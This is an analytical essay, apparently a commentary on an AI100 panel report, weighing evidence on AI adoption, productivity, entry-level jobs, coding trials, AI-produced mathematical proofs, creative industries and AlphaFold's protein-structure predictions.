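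The 53% and the ranking must therefore come from different measures. Estimates can differ that much even within one country. When the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2025, 54.6% said they used generative AI. Microsoft, which estimates use from data its own software collects, put the US at 28.3% for the second half of that year. Survey respondents may count a single use months ago, and Microsoft's data can miss use on other devices.

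### How many businesses use AI

Estimates for businesses differ even more. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, gives a figure of about 18%, while FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts it at more than half. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found 69%, and Stanford HAI reports 88%. They count different things:

| Source | Share using AI | What the figure counts |
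|---|---|---|
| Allen | about 18% | US firms in Census Bureau survey data, end of 2025 |
| FRED Blog | more than half | Businesses that paid for an AI product or service, September 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia that actively use AI, according to their senior executives |
| Stanford HAI | 88% | Surveyed organisations that used AI in 2025 |

Firm size probably explains much of the gap between 18% and 88%. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with five workers each and ten firms with 500 each. If nine of the small firms and nine of the large ones use AI, only 18% of firms use it, but those firms employ 83% of all workers. A survey that covers every firm will give a figure near the first number, and one that reaches mainly large organisations will give one near the second. Neither figure measures how many workers use AI themselves.

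The FRED Blog's figure counts payments, which are harder to exaggerate than survey answers. But the data appear to come from Ramp, which handles other companies' spending, and its customers may well be keener on new software than the average business.

Agents are at an earlier stage. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 their use was in single digits in nearly all business functions, such as marketing or human resources. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, gives much higher figures. In August 2026, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27% the year before. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

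These results are compatible because McKinsey asked about organisations, while the AI Index's figure is about functions. A company that uses agents only to write software counts fully in McKinsey's result but hardly at all in the AI Index's. The 2026 results show growth, nearly all of it in large companies.

Few firms seem to rely on AI for core work. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives and found that more than two-thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and also describe adoption as widespread but shallow. So the panel's title is right about consumers and large organisations, if using AI somewhere is enough. It is premature if it means that most businesses depend on AI.

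### What "not yet paying its way" means

According to Constantin, the panel bases its verdict that AI is "not yet paying its way" on macroeconomic data and company returns, neither of which shows AI's impact.

Taken literally, the claim about macroeconomic data is wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find effects of AI in several national statistics. Investment in data centres has risen sharply, and the prices of memory chips and other inputs have risen enough to raise headline inflation. AI model developers now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. The panel knows this, since its takeaway 4 describes AI investment as propping up parts of the US economy.

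The panel presumably means that the data don't yet show the benefits of using AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, even if no one ever finds a profitable use for it. The benefits of use should appear in productivity, the amount that workers produce per hour. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve agree with the panel about productivity, judging the effects to be small so far. They judge the effects on the labour market to be small and mixed.

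Some sellers of AI equipment are doing very well, and the panel notes that Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025, but it is less clear that the companies buying AI are benefiting. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (October 2026) quoted the chief economist of Apollo Global, an asset manager, who sees no financial payoff outside the technology industry and no sign of faster productivity growth. When Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about the previous three years, nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firms.

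### Why wide use can leave so little trace

One reason is that people use AI mostly outside work. Chatterji and colleagues classified more than 70% of ChatGPT messages as unrelated to work. AI can become mainstream because a billion people use it to plan holidays or settle arguments, but that use doesn't improve the accounts of any company except, in some cases, the AI developer.

People still spend few hours using AI at work. Stanford HAI cites studies that found productivity gains of 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development. If an executive is 26% more productive during their 1.5 hours a week with AI, they do work that would otherwise take about 1.9 hours. That saves 0.4 hours, or 1% of a 40-hour week. In 2025, Bick, Blandin and Deming asked workers directly and reached a similar estimate, 1.6% of all working hours. Spread over three years, that is about half a percentage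 point a year at most. US productivity growth often changes by more than a full point from one year to the next, so economists could easily miss a gain of that size.

Saved time also has to become extra output. Suppose an insurer takes ten days to settle a claim and spends one of them writing letters. An AI tool that halves the writing time cuts the total to nine and a half days. To do better, the insurer must also change how it inspects damage and approves payments. Rinehart (2026) makes the general point in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee that gains on individual tasks don't automatically become measurable gains for firms, and that the investments firms make alongside the technology matter enormously.

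Even a real gain may not turn into profit. If only one translation agency uses AI, it can charge its old prices and keep the savings. Once every agency has the same tool, competition pushes prices down and customers benefit instead. This is a problem for investors who want a return on AI, but not for the economy.

Some gains can look like losses in economic statistics. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying a software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Statisticians generally value in-house software at what it cost to make. A company that replaces a $100,000 purchase with $20,000 of its own staff's time may therefore appear to invest less, although it has the same software and $80,000 left over.

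### The value of free tools

GDP also leaves out most of the benefit people get from things they don't pay for. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Stanford HAI estimates the annual consumer surplus from generative AI in the US at $172 billion by early 2026, up from $112 billion one year earlier.

In 2025, Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis estimated how much generative AI is worth to its American users. They offered people a choice between keeping it for a month and being paid various sums to give it up. People valued it at an average of $98 a month, and about 82 million American adults were using it, which gives a total of roughly $97 billion a year.

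According to the AI Index, the median value per user tripled between 2025 and 2026, while total value rose by 54%. Unless the number of users fell, the average value per user rose by at most 54%. The typical user was therefore catching up with the enthusiasts, as one would expect if AI was becoming part of ordinary life.

The $172 billion surplus is about half a percent of US GDP. It shows how narrow the panel's two measures are, though it doesn't refute the panel, because those measures were never meant to include it. AI can benefit the public even if the people financing it get a poor return. Developers could try to capture some of the surplus by charging more, but users' ability to switch to another free chatbot limits how much developers can charge. The estimate is uncertain because the amount people would accept to give up every AI tool depends on how they imagine life without them.

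### Whether productivity gains are already visible

Brynjolfsson disagrees with the panel more directly. In a February 2026 *Financial Times* article, *The AI productivity take-off is finally visible*, he argued that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. Official revisions had just cut 2025 job growth by about 403,000, while estimates of output had stayed strong, which implied higher output per worker. He acknowledged that confirming a new trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

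In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, another economist, aleximas, changed his mind over the same kind of evidence. He had first written that the gains in individual studies weren't yet showing up in aggregate statistics, but by March 2026 he believed that a large upward revision contained signs of them.

The US has nearly 160 million payroll jobs, so revising employment down by 403,000 would raise output per worker by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Most of the gap between 2025's productivity growth of 2.7% and the past decade's average, which Brynjolfsson puts at 1.4%, must have another source. Carollo and colleagues, who completed most of their analysis in June, think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that were already at work before generative AI spread.

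Reports from companies are a little more favourable to Brynjolfsson. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity improvements with investors. That is weak evidence, because executives who have spent a lot on AI want investors to think it was worth it. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues also reported gains, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The gains came mainly from innovation and demand, not from cutting costs. New products take longer than redundancies to affect profits, and they are harder to credit to AI.

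The panel's argument about the present is the stronger one. The signs of a productivity boom are real but have other plausible explanations, and firms surveyed directly report small effects. These findings are weak evidence about the next few years. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the following three years and to reduce employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

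Economists also disagree about the long run. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts Brynjolfsson, who sees the potential for "massive productivity gains", with Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the US economy, that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, and that doing so would cut the cost of each by about 14%. Multiplying these three figures gives a productivity gain of less than 0.7% over the decade.

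The accuracy of the result depends on the three numbers. If AI could affect 40% of tasks, firms used it for half of them, and it cut costs by 30%, the gain would be 6%. Acemoglu took his estimates from studies of early chatbots and similar tools. Agents that can finish a week's work make all three look too low, though how much too low depends largely on how quickly firms adopt them.

### Slow organisations and fast models

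When factories first switched to electricity, many owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the floor to suit the work. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* notes that this took decades. It also cites evidence that manufacturing firms' productivity follows a J-shape after they adopt a new technology, falling before it rises.

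A hypothetical firm shows how productivity can fall at first. It has 100 employees who each produce one unit a week. It buys AI tools that make people 2% more productive, and assigns six employees to redesign procedures and train the rest. The other 94 produce about 96 units, so measured productivity drops by 4%. Two years later the redesign is finished, all 100 employees are back at their usual jobs, and the new procedures have raised the productivity gain from AI to 10%, so the firm produces 110 units a week. In the first year, the firm recorded the redesign as a cost, although it was an investment.

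A firm in the dip looks just like a firm that has wasted its money, so a believer in this argument can always say that the gains are still to come. A better test is whether firms that were early and thorough in adopting AI pull ahead of similar firms that weren't. The firms need to be similar because, as Yotzov and colleagues found, firms that are already more productive are more likely to use AI.

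In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Deciding how a hospital or a tax office should work is a very open-ended task, so AI may be least helpful with the organisational change that its effects depend on.

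Their view predicts the gap between mass use and small economic effects. Rapid progress is another reason for delay. At the rate METR measured, the length of the tasks that agents can finish grows about a hundredfold in two years. A company that spends two years redesigning its work around today's agents may find the design obsolete by the time it is finished, so waiting is sensible for some companies.

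But the history of electricity may be a poor guide to the speed of this change. Factory owners had to put up new buildings, while anyone with an internet connection can start using a better model on the day it comes out. Capable agents could also take over whole jobs, as a new employee does, with little redesign of existing procedures. And old firms don't have to change if new ones, organised around AI from the start, take their customers. Kapoor and his co-authors are most likely to be right about hospitals, schools and governments, which new competitors can't easily replace, and least likely to be right about software.

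### The public's part in the decision

Slow change would at least give people time to decide what they want from AI. According to takeaway 9, as Smith reports it, AI is reshaping billions of lives, "yet the public has had little say" in its development and deployment.

More than a billion people choose to use generative AI every week, and their choices influence companies, as the rush to release chatbots after ChatGPT showed. But users choose only among finished products. They can't use that choice to decide whether an employer screens job applications with AI, or whether a developer trains a model on what they once wrote online. Those decisions also affect people who have never opened a chatbot.

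In the November 2026 elections, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Constantin reports. Such measures probably reach the ballot mostly where opposition is already strong, and they concern the data centres rather than what AI models do. People depend on their governments to regulate the models, and only 31% of Americans trust theirs to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country in a survey that Stanford HAI cites.

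## Software, mathematics and creative work

Small effects on the whole economy can hide large effects on a few occupations. The AI100 panel's second takeaway compares AI with the World Wide Web. It contains three claims that need separate evidence: that people believed software development, mathematics and the creative industries were beyond AI's reach, that AI is now transforming them, and that other fields that seem immune will probably follow soon.

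### Who thought these fields were safe

The English text that Smith reproduces doesn't specify who held this belief. The German version from idw attributes it to the fields themselves.

Forecasters of work certainly held it. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated the probability that computers would become able to do each of 702 occupations. They and a group of machine learning researchers classified 70 occupations by hand, then fitted a model that predicted the rest from how much originality, dexterity and social skill each job required. Some of their estimates were:

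| Occupation | Probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 3.8% |
| Fine artists | 4.2% |
| Developers of application software | 4.2% |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% |
| Plumbers | 35% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |

Frey and Osborne expected originality to protect workers from automation. But they thought turning a finished specification into code was vulnerable, which is why they put programmers at much higher risk than developers.

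The panel is right that the belief was common, but many AI researchers never shared it, and their field had been trying to automate this work from the start. In 1956, a program called Logic Theorist proved 38 theorems from a standard work on logic. One of its creators, Herbert Simon, soon predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. GitHub released a preview of its coding assistant, Copilot, in June 2021, three months before the previous AI100 report.

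### How much code AI writes, and how much time it saves

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Google put the AI-written share of its new code at more than a quarter in October 2024 and at about half by early 2026. To measure use among programmers in general, Simone Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They estimated in *Science* in 2026 that AI had written 29% of new Python functions by American contributors at the end of 2024, and that this level of use had raised the amount of code people contributed by only 3.6%.

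The two figures differ so much because writing code is only part of a developer's job. Suppose coding takes up 30% of the week and AI does half of it. That frees 15% of the week, but if checking the AI's code uses a third of that time, the net saving is 10%. AI then writes half the code, while the developer's output rises by 11%.

AI may even have slowed experienced developers down in early 2025. METR tested this in a randomised trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Every developer did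 tasks of both kinds, so differences in skill between developers couldn't produce the result.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and repairing the ones they accepted. They also knew their projects so well that they learned little from the assistant.

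The trial is good evidence about this group and these tools, but much weaker evidence about beginners or people writing a new program from scratch. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten of the original developers returned, and this time their tasks took 18% less time with AI. For 47 new developers, the saving was 4%. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown, so neither result is conclusive.

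METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. This can lower the measured saving a lot. For example, if a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 60% of the time on five of them and nothing on the others, the average saving is 30%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks where AI helps, the trial measures a saving of 17%.

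METR decided to redesign the experiment. The developers' reluctance is a sign that AI had changed how they worked, but it doesn't prove that they worked faster, since the developers in the first trial had also been sure that AI was helping. The panel's word "transforming" is accurate for how people produce code, but trials have not yet measured the effect of agents that can finish a week's work.

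### Entry-level jobs

The panel's report treats AI's effects on work as "contested", according to Stanford HAI. The other Stanford project, the AI Index, takes a firmer position. According to the summary in MediaWell's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), workforce disruption "has moved from prediction to reality" and is affecting young workers first.

The strongest evidence for that position comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used data from ADP, which processes the pay of millions of Americans. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations in the same firms. Older workers in the exposed occupations saw no such fall. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25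 had dropped by nearly 20% from its peak.

Rising interest rates and technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic could also explain the pattern, which began in late 2022. The economists compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of a bad year for the whole firm, and the pattern persisted when they left out technology companies. But a firm under pressure may stop hiring juniors in some occupations before others, for reasons unrelated to AI. The early date also casts some doubt on AI as the cause, because the first ChatGPT was a poor substitute for a junior developer.

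Other analysts find little effect on employment. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Yale's Budget Lab found no clear sign that AI was affecting employment in its 14 October analysis. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that concludes AI is not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment.

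These findings can all be true. If young people in highly exposed occupations made up 2% of all workers, a 13% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about a quarter of a percent. That is hard to see in national data, even though recent computer science graduates would clearly notice it.

Surveys about lost jobs can miss the same people. In the summer of 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, while 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent of the American workforce is about five million people, but the figure depends on workers knowing why they lost their jobs, and it leaves out graduates who were never hired. In *AI and the Job Market*, Lorica (2026)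 therefore recommends watching hiring as well as layoffs, and writes that AI is changing work faster than it is changing employment.

The number of studies on each side does little to settle the question. *AI & Jobs*, by the American advocacy group TechEquity, reviewed 28 widely cited studies and counted 13 that find or predict significant displacement. That count combines predictions of job losses with measurements of them, which are very different kinds of evidence. The panel's caution about the whole labour market is justified, but for young people in exposed occupations, the payroll evidence of harm outweighs the evidence against it.

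### Mathematics after the Olympiad

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Each scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. The best AI result the year before was 28, according to Stanford HAI. The 2024 system needed people to translate the problems into a formal language and took up to three days on some. The 2025 models read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the students' time limit of four and a half hours.

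Olympiad problems have known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon, so the medals did not show that AI could do research. Epoch AI built FrontierMath to test something closer to research. Problems in its hardest tier, Tier 4, can take specialists weeks. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the one remaining problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

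Even Tier 4 has limits as a test of research. The people who wrote the problems already know the answers, and a program checks only the final result, so a model can get credit without a complete proof. OpenAI also paid for much of the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems. These objections don't apply when a model proves something that nobody had been able to prove.

#### The Unique Games Conjecture

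OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026. The conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns a type of puzzle. In one example, every guest at a large party must wear one of ten colours, and each rule links two guests so that either one's colour determines the other's. If Ana wears red, Ben must wear blue, and if she wears green, he must wear yellow.

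If all the rules can be obeyed at once, a solution is easy to find. You can pick a colour for Ana, work out Ben's, then work out the colours of everyone linked to Ben, and continue until the whole group is coloured. If this leads to a contradiction, you start again with another colour for Ana. Each group of linked guests needs at most ten attempts.

The method fails if even a few rules have to be broken, because nobody knows which ones, and one wrong step gives the wrong colours to everyone further along the chain. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can be obeyed from one in which at most 1% can. NP-hard means that an efficient method for this problem would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

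The proof matters because computer scientists had already shown what would follow from it. One consequence concerns the problem of dividing people into two teams to separate as many pairs of rivals as possible. A method from 1995 guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and researchers had looked for a better guarantee ever since. The proof shows that achieving one is NP-hard, and it sets similar limits for many other problems.

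In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. This suggests that the model did more than assemble steps from the literature. OpenAI also published a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches Khot's, but that is far less work than checking the proof.

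#### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying matrices is most of what a neural network does. The method taught in schools takes about n³ operations to multiply two tables with n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Cutting a large table into four blocks, and each block into four more, repeats the saving at every level and lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.81. Researchers then spent more than half a century lowering the exponent further.

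| Method | Exponent | Increase in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best known before October 2026 | 2.37 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |

For tables with a million rows and columns, n^2.25 is about 30,000 times smaller than n³. The exponent leaves out fixed overheads, so this doesn't mean that AI chips will soon run 30,000 times faster. For the earlier record methods, these overheads were so large that nobody used the methods in practice.

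On 24 November OpenAI added a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, so the answer is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Such a proof has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, whereas finding a faster method takes one good idea. Many experts had expected the exponent to be 2, so the model reached a true answer that would have conflicted with most of its training text.

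An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared the same month. The hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859.

#### What came too late for the panel

The panel did most of its writing before any of this. Panel member Iyad Rahwan says in hpd's *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden* (2026) that the group made the most progress at a workshop in Oxford in early 2026, followed by many rounds of feedback. By then it could draw on the Olympiad medals and some modest new results. In May 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications instead of the 49 that Strassen's method needs. Models had also begun to solve some of the less famous problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

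GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score, the Unique Games proof and the faster matrix method all came in the last ten weeks before publication. The proof that 9/4 is the limit came two weeks after publication, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also from November, was too late for the panel too. These results greatly strengthen the panel's claim. "Transforming mathematics" was a generous description of a promising tool in early 2026, but by December it understated the change in how mathematical results are proved. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and explain why an answer is true. The famous conjectures tested neither skill, because people had chosen and stated them long before.

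### Earnings and taste in creative work

Nobody can prove that an illustration is correct, so the evidence on creative work comes from what people buy and what they like.

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative AI on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, before and after generative AI tools came out. Some worked in occupations exposed to the tools and others in less exposed ones. If both groups had been following similar trends, a gap that opens when a tool is released is probably due to the tool. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in writing-related work got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. After the release of the image generators DALL·E 2 and Midjourney, those in image-related work got 3.7% fewer jobs and earned 9.4% less.

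Earnings fell more than the number of jobs, so the average job must also have paid less, by roughly 3% for writing and 6% for images. Freelancers with a record of excellent work were not protected. The study covers a few months on one website, and some freelancers may have found clients elsewhere. However, the tools of 2022 were much worse than today's.

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had several AI models and writers with graduate training write short passages in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Then 28 writing experts and 131 ordinary readers compared the passages without knowing who or what had written them. When the models had only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality (a value below 1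 favours the human writers). After the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author, the experts preferred the AI writing, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality and about 8 for faithfulness to the author's style.

The experts therefore originally objected to the way chatbots usually write, and cheap training removed that objection. Passages of a few hundred words can't show whether a model can hold a reader's interest for 400 pages or invent a style worth imitating.

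Deezer, a French music streaming company, reported in November 2025 that 34% of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated, but that these tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of listening. Much of that listening came from bots used to collect royalties fraudulently.

AI has mostly become one more tool inside creative companies. *Understanding the impact of AI in the creative industries* (LSE Growth Lab, 2025) reviews the global evidence and was funded by Netflix, which has an interest in cheaper production. It reports that AI has brought better visual effects, faster post-production and more complex video games, along with worries about jobs in some sectors. It also cites a figure from Adobe, which sells generative AI tools, that 83% of professionals now use generative AI.

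Staff at HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette say their employers are building AI into the work without telling the public or asking authors, according to a *WIRED* investigation relayed in a newsletter by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. American publishers have meanwhile been suing AI companies over copyright. For creative work, then, the panel's claim holds for how people produce images and routine text and for what they earn from it, but much less well for what audiences choose to hear or read.

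### Why proofs came before plumbing

AI has succeeded with programs and proofs partly because a machine can check them. But this can't fully explain where AI succeeds, because images have no such checker and illustrators were still among the first people to lose income.

A person can do the checker's job if the work is quick to judge. A client who asks for ten pictures can reject nine in a few seconds, but choosing one novel out of ten takes weeks of reading. This may be one reason AI has affected stock illustration more than literary fiction.

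The panel makes its own exception for skilled manual work such as plumbing. Plumbing is very easy to check, since a joint either leaks or doesn't, but mistakes can do serious damage. A model that finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 20 is extremely useful, because the 19 failures waste only a little electricity. A robot plumber with the same success rate would cause water damage on 19 jobs out of 20. Robots also lack an equivalent of the web, with its trillions of words, from which to learn how a rusted pipe feels when it is about to break.

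AI has advanced fastest where it can fail many times with little harm or expense, and where a person or a program can quickly recognise a success. This explains why Frey and Osborne's ranking of mathematicians and plumbers turned out to be the wrong way round. It also suggests that plumbers may not be protected permanently, because robots could make their millions of failed attempts in simulation if simulations become realistic enough.

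The same reasoning applies to the panel's forecast about other fields. Models already score between 60% and 90% on tests of tax, corporate finance and legal reasoning, according to Stanford HAI. A draft tax return costs almost nothing to produce, but a mistake in it may go unnoticed until an audit three years later, so a score of 90% is less useful there than in programming, where a test fails within seconds. Economic analysis may be easier to change. Jason Furman, a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that about ten people with AI could do much of the council's analytical work, according to EconoTimes. The panel is probably right that more office work will follow, but its forecast is hard to prove wrong because it doesn't list the fields or give a date.

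### How far the Web comparison holds

The panel cites journalism, music and retail as precedents, but "disruption" by the Web meant something different in each. American newspapers cut their newsroom staff from about 71,000 in 2008 to 31,000 in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center. US revenue from recorded music fell by more than half between 1999 and 2014, then recovered as people began paying for streaming. Physical stores lost market share slowly, and online sales made up only about 16% of American retail sales in 2024, thirty years after Amazon's founding.

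The comparison helps show that variety, and how newcomers can gain while established firms lose. It also places AI among technologies that societies have absorbed before. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, likewise puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and argues against treating it as a separate species.

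The comparison with the Web is misleading about which costs fall. The Web made it cheaper to distribute an article or a song, but somebody still had to make it. Newspapers lost their advertising, while demand for reporters' work remained. Generative AI makes it cheaper to produce the article or song itself, so it competes directly with the people who used to do that work, as the Upwork freelancers found.

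AI also differs from the Web in who owns it. CERN, the physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee invented the Web, gave the technology away in 1993, and anyone could set up a site on equal terms. The panel warns in takeaway 5 that a few American and Chinese organisations control the most advanced AI. A software company that depends on their models has less freedom than a shop that opened a website in 1998 did.

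The comparison also overstates how much time there is to adapt. People have taken up AI faster than they took up the internet, and the technology is changing faster. American newspapers began publishing online in the mid-1990s, more than ten years before their worst job cuts. AI went from solving one in 20 of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving nearly all of them in 14 months.

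## Science and medicine

The AI100 panel sees AI cutting research from years to months or weeks, according to the wording published by idw. New drugs, however, still have to be tested in experiments and eventually in patients, which takes much longer than the minutes a program needs to check a formal proof. The panel treats the 2024 Nobel Prizes in Physics and Chemistry as recognition of AI's effect on science, and expects AI-powered laboratories to be normal within a decade.

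These claims mix three roles for AI. In the search for a new antibiotic, a model can predict a quantity, such as how strongly a molecule slows bacterial growth. It can propose something new, such as a molecule or a hypothesis about why an older drug stopped working. Or it can run the whole investigation, planning the tests, interpreting the results and deciding what to do next. AI is much better established at predicting than at running investigations. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) divides the roles more finely, with levels of AI autonomy for each stage of research.

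### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long, that folds into a shape. Much of what the protein does in the body depends on that shape. Measuring it with X-rays or an electron microscope can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2021, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids.

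The system first searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines them up in a table, with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain. If position 10 carries a positive charge and position 50 a negative one in some species, and the charges are swapped in others, the two positions probably touch, because a mutation that changed only one would have broken the attraction between them.

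A second table holds a list of numbers for every pair of positions, which makes 90,000 pairs for a chain of 300. The network updates both tables 48 times, using a form of attention, and each table influences the other. Some of the updates combine the estimates for three positions at once, which makes it easy for the network to learn that distances must be consistent. For example, if position 10 is within 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of position 50, and position 50 is within 5 ångströms of position 90, then positions 10 and 90 can't be more than 10 ångströms apart.

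Another part of the network converts the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece that can move and turn freely. All the pieces start at the same point, and eight rounds of adjustment move them into place. The system then feeds its result back in and repeats the calculation three times. It also estimates how accurate each part of the structure is, on a scale from 0 to 100. DeepMind trained the system on about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured.

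The best test of AlphaFold 2's accuracy was CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody could have trained on the answers. The contest's main score averages the shares of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. Shares of 75%, 90%, 95% and 100%, for example, give a score of 90, which researchers informally regard as comparable with a laboratory measurement. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 in the hardest category. Its median error for the backbone of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

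"Years to weeks" is, if anything, an understatement for this one step of research, since a prediction often takes minutes. DeepMind has released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold 2 does not predict the path by which a chain folds, how a protein moves, or what shape it takes when a drug binds. Many proteins have sections with no fixed shape, and predictions for those sections have low confidence scores. The model is also unreliable at predicting how a single mutation changes a structure, and it does worse when a protein has few known relatives. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with laboratory data in 2023 and found very substantial errors in about 10% of the most confident ones. Chemists who want to fit a drug into a protein therefore still need to measure the protein's structure in the laboratory.

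AI prediction has also succeeded in weather forecasting. Stanford HAI notes that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now uses AI models operationally. These models learned from decades of weather records. Forecasters also get faster and more frequent feedback than researchers in most other sciences, because they find out within days whether a prediction was right.

### What the Nobel Prizes recognised

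Half of the 2024 Chemistry prize went to Jumper and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, for predicting protein structures. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for computational protein design. Baker became known for Top7, a protein unlike any in nature, which his group designed in 2003 by searching for sequences and shapes with low energy. The software they used did not include a neural network, though Stanford HAI describes the whole prize as being for "AI-driven" work. Baker's group later became a leader in designing proteins with AI.

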